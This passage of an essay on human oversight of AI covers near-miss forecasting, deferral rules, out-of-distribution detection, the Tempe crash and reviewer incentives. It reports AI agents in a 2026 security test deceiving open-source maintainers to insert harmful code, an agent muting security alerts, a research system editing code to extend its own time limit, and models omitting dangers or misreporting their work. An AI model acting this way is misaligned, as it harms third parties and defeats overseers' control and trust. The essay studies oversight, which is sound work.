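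All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet. Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* illustrates the risk with Russell's turkey, which expects food every day because it has always been fed, until the farmer slaughters it for Christmas. After 300 mornings with breakfast, the rule of three would put the chance of the turkey going hungry the next day below 1%, which is correct if the next morning is like the previous 300.

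A clean test record gives no upper bound on how often unanticipated events occur or how badly the system behaves when they do. More testing helps only if the tests happen to include such events, and sometimes they cannot, as Wiener noted about learning from nuclear war.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Developers can learn more from a test by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. A model might refuse a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". From the requests they test, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

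To see how the forecast works, suppose the worst of 100 test requests succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase. It would therefore fall to 2 and then 1, so the worst of 10,000 requests would succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A company that sampled one answer to each of its 1,000 test requests would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

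In their main test, the researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a trend to the ten worst requests in sets of 100 to 1,000, then predicted how bad the worst request would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when a single failure could be catastrophic.

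Jones and colleagues make clear that the method still assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as users' requests. People must also specify a behaviour before they can measure its probability. The method can therefore warn of unforeseen routes to a harm that people have already thought of, but it cannot estimate the chance of a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### When the system hands a case to a person

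If developers cannot list the strange cases in advance, perhaps the system can identify them as they come up. Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person because it judges itself too likely to be wrong. The standard rule for when to do this comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, E the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Acting costs pE on average and asking costs c, so the system should hand over the case when

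p > c/E.

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, a person should review any case with more than a 0.5% chance of error. Acting without review would cost $20 on average at a 2% chance of error, but only $1 at a 0.1% chance.

This version of the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only a share r of the errors, the threshold rises to c/(rE). At the 13.6% that Anthropic's hired testers achieved, the threshold would be about 3.7%. A system with poor reviewers should therefore ask them less often.

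Deferral can also make the reviewer's job easier. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 10,000 cases and defers 200 cases, including ten of the errors. The reviewer then finds errors in 5% of cases instead of 0.2%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but nobody reviews the cases with the other ten errors.

Those ten may well include the most unusual cases, because Chow's rule relies on the system's own estimate of p. If an unusual case has a true error chance of 50% but the system estimates 0.1%, the system acts and loses $500 on average to save a $5 review. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because it would have to fall below 0.1%, which could also send a large share of the ordinary cases to review.

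Developers may not notice the problem either. They usually check such estimates by comparing them with how often the system is wrong. If the strange cases make up one in 10,000, and the system's estimate of 0.1% is right for all the others, its overall error rate will be about 0.105%, so the estimates will look excellent.

A system can also recognise that a situation is unusual but send people more requests than they can handle. In December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

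This can happen even if every request is sensible. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours and that each request takes a minute to answer. Two operators can handle this. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 100 operators. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for each review, but an unusual event can affect every car at once and raise that penalty just when the cars most need reviews.

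Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. Its remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This probably makes sense for dead traffic lights, but it only covers an event that has already happened. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

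### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, could test whether an input resembles the system's training data, regardless of how confident the system is. The detector might measure the distance from each new input to the nearest training example and pass the case to a person if the distance is too large. A program trained on adults' chest X-rays could then reject a child's X-ray instead of confidently misreading it.

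Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult because the detector has to learn from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, examines when a learning method can get ever closer to the best available detector as it receives more familiar data, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. It proves that no method can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

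For example, suppose each input is a single number, and the familiar ones are spread between 0 and 1. In one world, the unfamiliar inputs all lie above 1, so the best detector accepts everything up to 1. In another, most of the inputs between 0.9 and 1 are unfamiliar, so the best detector rejects those too. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any given method must draw the same boundary in both, and it will be wrong in at least one.

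Both false nuclear alarms fit this pattern. The training tape in 1979 and the sunlight in 1983 each produced signals like those of a real attack, so a detector that examined only those signals would not have flagged them as unfamiliar.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is not guaranteed in general. Fang and colleagues show that one common type of neural network can then learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirements by allowing any kind of detector and letting the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem, with no fixed limit. Detection can still be impossible, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing the familiar from the unfamiliar.

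They also show that detection is possible if a known minimum distance separates every familiar input from every unfamiliar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. Certain assumptions about how smoothly the inputs are distributed also suffice.

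These theorems do not show that detectors fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors do reasonably well on standard tests, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, as a holiday photograph differs from X-rays.

But any guarantee needs an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which is a problem when the aim is to catch something nobody anticipated. For AI agents, a clear separation seems especially doubtful. The OpenAI agent that suppressed alerts to the security team did so during a repair. Muting a noisy alert is common, but this was dangerous because of what the alert was for. Conversely, most unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so a detector sensitive enough to catch subtle differences would send its overseers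 many false alarms.

### What a model leaves out of its report

AI systems sometimes do not report dangers they can detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether giving a model a narrow task makes it omit dangers it would otherwise report. The idea comes from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules did not report an inserted picture of a gorilla.

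Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans. Each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave every description to four models with each of three instructions, one at a time: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report the nodule and mention nothing else.

When asked to report everything, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to mention nothing else, none of them reported it. Shin calls the difference between what a model reports when asked openly and during a narrow task the "inattentional gap". Each model was given the same description in every condition, so a lack of medical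 knowledge cannot explain the gap.

The result for the strictest instruction is not very surprising, since the models followed it. The result for the ordinary work-up request is more worrying. A doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to know about a collapsed lung, and would probably assume from a thorough answer that nothing else was wrong. The models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have done well on a test of nodule assessment alone.

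The gap also appeared with images. Shin placed a star or a faint disc on 12 chest images and asked the same four models to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting ribs, the two GPT models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

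More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the medical descriptions, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding during a narrow task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instructions forbade it to mention any other finding. The GPT-5 figure for the ordinary work-up is based on only nine usable comparisons, because the model often reached its output limit before answering. Still, the difference between Opus and the others suggests that developers can reduce the gap through training.

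A second model can also help. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the reports. GPT-4o mini had omitted the dangerous finding from all 24 reports, and Claude caught every omission. It raised three false alarms on 24 similar descriptions with no such finding. Claude did much better than the people in Anthropic's approval experiment, but its task was easier because the descriptions stated the findings in words and its instructions specified what sort of omission to look for.

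The study has a single author, and language models judged the answers, although two judges agreed closely and Shin checked a sample. The dangers were also well known in medicine. The experiment shows that a model may leave out a danger it can recognise, which is a different problem from failing to recognise a new one. In either case, though, the overseer gets a report with no warning.

### Whether people foresee what AI does not

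If neither tests nor the AI system can be relied on for a warning, the natural fallback is human imagination, as the 2022 Quillette essay argues. It describes machine learning as inherently backward-looking and offers Petrov as an example of human judgment in a situation new to both him and the machine. If this argument were generally right, people should be better than AI at predicting new events, which forecasting competitions can partly test.

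AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench tests both on questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction platforms. In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system on the platform questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July an AI system from the company Cassi AI had overtaken superforecasters on those questions. Across both kinds of question, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from them.

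That result has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The company has an obvious financial interest, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

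Entrants can also copy other people's forecasts, because ForecastBench shows them the current market price for questions from prediction platforms. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price and that none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it.

The most recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), used fresh forecasts from ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus and compared them with those of a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial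 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, though the people who enter that contest are not necessarily the world's best.

There is now little evidence that expert forecasters are much better than the best AI systems at predicting events a few months ahead. Most overseers are not expert forecasters and probably do worse than those who are. But forecasting tournaments only test predictions about events that somebody has already thought of. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. A forecaster given that question needs to estimate a probability, but an overseer may first have to think of the question. Good Judgment points out that no benchmark measures this work of finding the right questions.

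AI systems can write forecasting questions too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave its system 2,500 starting points from news articles and forecasts of large companies' revenue. The system produced 14,073 candidate questions, of which 1,499 passed checks for clarity, difficulty and whether anyone could settle the answer. This shows that AI can ask new questions about matters already in the news. It is much weaker evidence that a similar system would have asked, before 1983, what the satellite would register when the sun, the clouds and a missile base lined up, a question the satellite's human designers did not ask.

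Even when a rare catastrophe has been anticipated, forecasting scores give forecasters little reward for taking it seriously. The widely used Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a true chance of one in 1,000, a forecaster who calls it impossible has an average penalty only 0.000001 higher than one who gives the correct probability. Forecasting a 55% chance of heads for a fair coin raises the average penalty by 2,500 times as much. A logarithmic score severely penalises the forecaster who called the event impossible, but only if it happens during the tournament.

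Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters spend little effort on what they might be missing. In *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026), an AI grader ranked how prominent ten habits of good forecasters were in the explanations for forecasts on 1,367 questions. Three of these habits concern blind spots: imagining how the forecast could fail, considering how someone else would read the evidence, and looking for "wildcards" that no trend would predict. The rates at which these three habits ranked among the top three add up to 61% for FutureSearch's own forecaster, 15% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Looking for wildcards ranked in the top three only 2.9% of the time for FutureSearch's forecaster and less than 1% of the time for the other three.

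FutureSearch's forecaster was also the most accurate, but Schwarz, who writes for the company, cautions that the habits may not explain its accuracy. The analysis doesn't show that people do better, because it did not grade human explanations in the same way.

People and AI can also share a blind spot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example is from the summer of 2026, when they estimated only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss at 5% would prove little, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss. Forecasters may underestimate progress because they start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust only slightly, which works well in most fields.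 If people and AI both reason this way, adding a human forecaster would not help much with an event that breaks the pattern.

People may still be better than AI at predicting the consequences of an action. An overseer deciding whether to let an agent proceed needs a conditional forecast, such as how likely the company is to lose data if the agent changes a particular setting. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and experts there still thought in late 2026 that top superforecasters were better. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result. Nobody can replay the real world, so an overseer who stops an agent rarely learns what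 would have happened otherwise.

The Hindustan Times article predicts that people will keep another advantage, the ability to collect information in the real world. Petrov, too, could draw on more than the satellite's signal. An overseer who sees only the agent's own account of its work lacks this advantage.

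## Understanding and stopping a failure in time

An overseer who spots a failure may still be too late. After noticing that something is wrong, a person has to work out what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible,

counting from the moment the failure begins. Wiener's driver, who reacts too slowly to miss the wall, fails this time condition by a second or so. His bottle manufacturer fails it by six months.

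Because the time each stage takes adds to the total, speeding up one stage helps little if another takes most of the time. Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's customer records, and the company has eight hours to restore them before the next backup overwrites the last good copy. An employee checks the agent's work once a day, then needs two hours to work out what has happened and stop it. The employee will be in time only if the check falls within the first six hours. If the failure is equally likely to start at any time of day, the chance of that is 6/24, or 25%. Halving the response time to one hour raises the chance to 29%, while checking twice a day raises it to 50%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the check always reveals the problem, and people often miss rare failures.

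### Why the person who takes over is slow

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people respond slowly when automation fails, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate everything they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

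Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Skills fade without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after a long period of monitoring. If the readings start to swing after that person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are responsible. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

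The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand keep in mind the latest readings, their predictions about what the plant will do next, and decisions they have half made. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to take over in an emergency must act without that preparation.

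If the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong that requires unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is out of practice and suddenly overloaded.

Automation can also hide a failure until little time is left to stop it. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, a controller can keep the water level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge called this camouflage and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. An AI agent that works around each error it meets could hide a growing problem in much the same way.

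Watching a computer more closely may not help. Bainbridge, like Wiener, thought that a computer can make decisions too fast for anyone to check them as they happen, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Her paper is an argument supported by a few industrial studies, and it does not estimate how large these effects are. But researchers can test her claim that people lose skills they no longer use.

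### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 doctors in Poland, which compared 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of those afterwards.

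That is a fall of about a fifth, which fits the pattern Bainbridge would have expected. However, the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the two periods fell in different seasons. Because the result comes from one study in one country, the review treats it as a signal that needs further testing.

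A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
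|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. They found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last.

The trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely, at least on its own measure. Across all 13 doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.95 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The fall in Poland corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, which is below that interval. But the two studies measured different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. The Norwegian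 measure leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, so doctors could have become worse at finding those without affecting the results.

Ordinary learning may also have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, whose last period came about 17 months after their first. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last period. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they reviewed the past records of only six doctors.

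The evidence that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy is mixed. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's claim, because doctors who use the software still handle the instrument and look at the screen throughout every procedure. Someone who approves an agent's code may go a year without writing any, so their skills could fade much faster. None of these studies measured the effect of a comparable break from practice.

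### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour while an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

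| Seconds before impact | Software | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
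| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian. The employee braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not recognise that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crossing, although they were foreseeable. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators were trained for people crossing mid-block and told the NTSB that they occasionally met them.

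The NTSB thinks an attentive driver would probably have started to see the pedestrian when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious, because the car was still about 243 feet away and could stop in about 70, which would have given the driver closer to 2.7 seconds. That is enough for someone watching the road to meet the time condition, because noticing a pedestrian, understanding the danger and deciding to brake happen almost at once.

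A driver who waited for an alert from Uber's software could not have prevented the collision. Uber had made the driver the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected the emergency, would have been too late, because the driver would have had to start braking within about a tenth of a second. A useful alert would have had to come while the software was still switching between classifications, and Uber would then have had to accept many false alarms. Uber was already worried about false alarms, which is why the software suppressed hard braking for a second. Even after that second, the software would not brake hard, because Uber had set it to do so only if braking could avoid a collision altogether, not if it could only make one less severe.

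The employee's delay was in noticing the problem. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. It also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising a machine that rarely fails.

Uber had removed two safeguards that could have saved time. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, while some competitors, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because the radar signals might interfere with each other. When the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with that system working, the car either avoided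 the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. That would have been within about 1.6 seconds of first detecting the pedestrian, and well before most drivers would have responded. But Uber was describing how the new software would handle a crash its engineers had already studied.

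### Three days in July 2026

The failure in Tempe took less than six seconds, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had days to notice a failure in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

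In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to win its maintainers' approval. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

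The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff started to review the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert. Even if the activity began at the very end of 25 July, it went unnoticed for more than two days. The response took at most about 2% of the total time, so halving it would have saved at most half an hour.

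The Indian Express quotes the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". That fairly describes the hour after the alert, but the activity had gone undetected for days before it. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.

Someone outside AISI stopped the worst attempt. A maintainer of the software project refused to accept the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of this attempt from AISI's technical report, which runs to 34.5 hours. During that time an outsider posted a public warning and the agent responded with denials, so outsiders apparently recognised the danger before AISI did.

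AISI's staff were on the loop, but the maintainer was in the loop and had no deadline, because the code could not reach the project's users until a maintainer accepted it. Enough time does not guarantee a good decision. Anthropic's testers could also take as long as they liked over each approval, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

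This account comes mostly from AISI itself, which made the mistake and says it intends to work with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on an outside review. But AISI does not seem to be the only organisation that is slow to notice failures. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A review like this can prevent later incidents, but it happens too late to stop the ones it finds.

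AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It tightened its limits on internet access, redesigned its tests and added real-time monitoring, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What it takes to follow an agent's work

Live monitoring saves time only if whoever is watching can understand what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how hard this is by observing a computational biology laboratory. Its biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and judge whether the agents do them properly.

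One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Checking only the answer could not have revealed the mistake, and the same shortcut would have given a wrong result with a less typical fly.

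Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, could check the analysis with a graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line for one leg should rise as the line for the other falls. If the lines didn't do this, he could see at a glance that something had already gone wrong.

This is a good example of how an overseer can understand a failure faster. It relies on knowing how flies walk, the kind of knowledge Bainbridge feared operators would lose. It can also miss some mistakes. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph still looks right.

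The alternative is to read everything the agent did, which takes a long time even for simple work. Passi and Singh describe another study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words per minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them before judging whether any step was wrong. Asking the agent for a summary is faster, but Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own work can be incomplete or false.

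Passi and Singh argue that monitoring an agent live is harder than reviewing its work afterwards. The overseer faces the same mass of detail while the agent keeps changing its plans, and an early misunderstanding can spread through everything that follows. This is plausible, but their fieldwork does not test it directly, because the researchers they studied did not watch agents continuously and instead examined the results and records after the agents had finished. The study also covers only one laboratory and does not measure how often such mistakes occur or how long people take to find them.

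A stop or pause button is a weak safeguard on its own because it shortens only the time people take to act, which was probably short already. Passi and Singh think the companies that build agents often concentrate on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

### Buying time

Defenders of human oversight can cite Bainbridge's own conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. If so, the sensible response is to remove the pressure by making harm slower to become irreversible, or by preparing people to respond faster.

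In the example of the deleted records, the employee who checked once a day was in time in only 25% of cases because the company could restore the records for just eight hours. If it could restore them for 27 hours, a daily check followed by a two-hour response would always be in time, provided that the check revealed the problem. Keeping deleted records for a month would also give the employee about 30 chances to notice the problem. These would help less than 30 independent checks, because someone who sees nothing wrong in a log on Monday may well see nothing wrong in it on Tuesday.

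The company can make the agent wait for approval before it takes an action that cannot be undone, as the software project did. Requiring approval for every action would make the agent as slow as its reviewers, so it makes sense to delay only the irreversible ones. Deletions and payments are easy to identify as irreversible, but other actions look harmless and easy to reverse when they are neither. The OpenAI agent that muted security alerts could have quickly switched them back on, but that would not have recovered the time in which a real attack went unreported.

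The effects of a mistake can also become irreversible over time. A laboratory can correct a file with shifted labels in a few minutes, but if other researchers have already spent a year on experiments based on it, they cannot recover that time. Some harms, such as a death or the publication of a secret, are irreversible from the start.

Another way to save time is to stop first and understand later. AISI ended all the runs within an hour, then spent days working out what the agents had done. It could do this because stopping a test does little harm. For processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge recommended making the shutdown automatic. An aircraft can't be stopped in flight, so somebody has to keep it in the air while working out what is wrong. Many uses of AI fall between these cases. For example, the Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout added to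 the congestion.

The mechanism for stopping an AI also has to work. Passi and Singh recount that the company Sakana AI put a time limit on experiments run by a system it was testing for automating scientific research. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Regular drills can help people decide and act faster. Bainbridge thought that operators could "buy time" in fairly fast failures with responses that practice had made automatic, but only if they trained often on a realistic simulator. She also suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. For someone who supervises a coding agent, the equivalent might be to write some of the code without it. After the Tempe crash, Uber added emergency manoeuvres to its operators' training and put a second employee back in each car.

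Drills have the same limit as planted tests, since a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. But trainers can use faults that are unknown to the trainees, who then practise diagnosing a problem instead of following a procedure. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice from real failures. Managers of these systems will also find that spending the hardest to justify.

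Drills do less to help people notice a failure, which was the slow stage for the people in charge both in Tempe and at AISI. Rehearsing an emergency stop would not have helped the Tempe employee, who was looking at her phone, and AISI's staff already responded quickly once the alert reached them.

Bainbridge concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, to failures that take only a few seconds and give no warning, such as a fault in a pressurised water reactor. She did not think that training or better displays would be enough. If engineers cannot provide an automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the plant.

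## Who has the duty, authority and incentive to intervene

The employee in the Tempe test car had a brake pedal, a view of the road and instructions to watch it, but at almost every moment, watching would have made no difference. Anyone who oversees a reliable system is in a similar position. An employer who wants careful oversight must therefore give people a reason to keep watching as well as the power to act on what they see.

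### The price of a careful check

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careful human review becomes more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose that checking a case takes time and effort that the reviewer values at c, that the AI fails with probability p, and that the reviewer earns a reward R only for catching a failure. If a check always reveals a failure when there is one, checking earns pR on average. The reviewer has an incentive to check only if pR is at least c, so the reward must be at least c/p, which rises as the AI fails less often.

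If a check costs the reviewer $10 and the reviewer handles 50 cases a day, the numbers are:

| Failure rate, p | Smallest reward that motivates checking | Average time between rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | 2 working days |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 20 working days |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | 200 working days |

An automated check that runs before human review has the same effect as a better AI. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, so a person who reviews only what it lets through sees about a ninth as many failures and needs a reward about nine times as large.

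Although the reward grows, the employer's average bill in this example stays at $10 per case, because the employer pays the larger reward less often. The bill rises if the employer instead pays for correct results, as many firms do. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general model of this kind, with Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. A reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e), and then catches an AI error with probability q(e). The final output is correct with probability

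1 − p(1 − q(e)).

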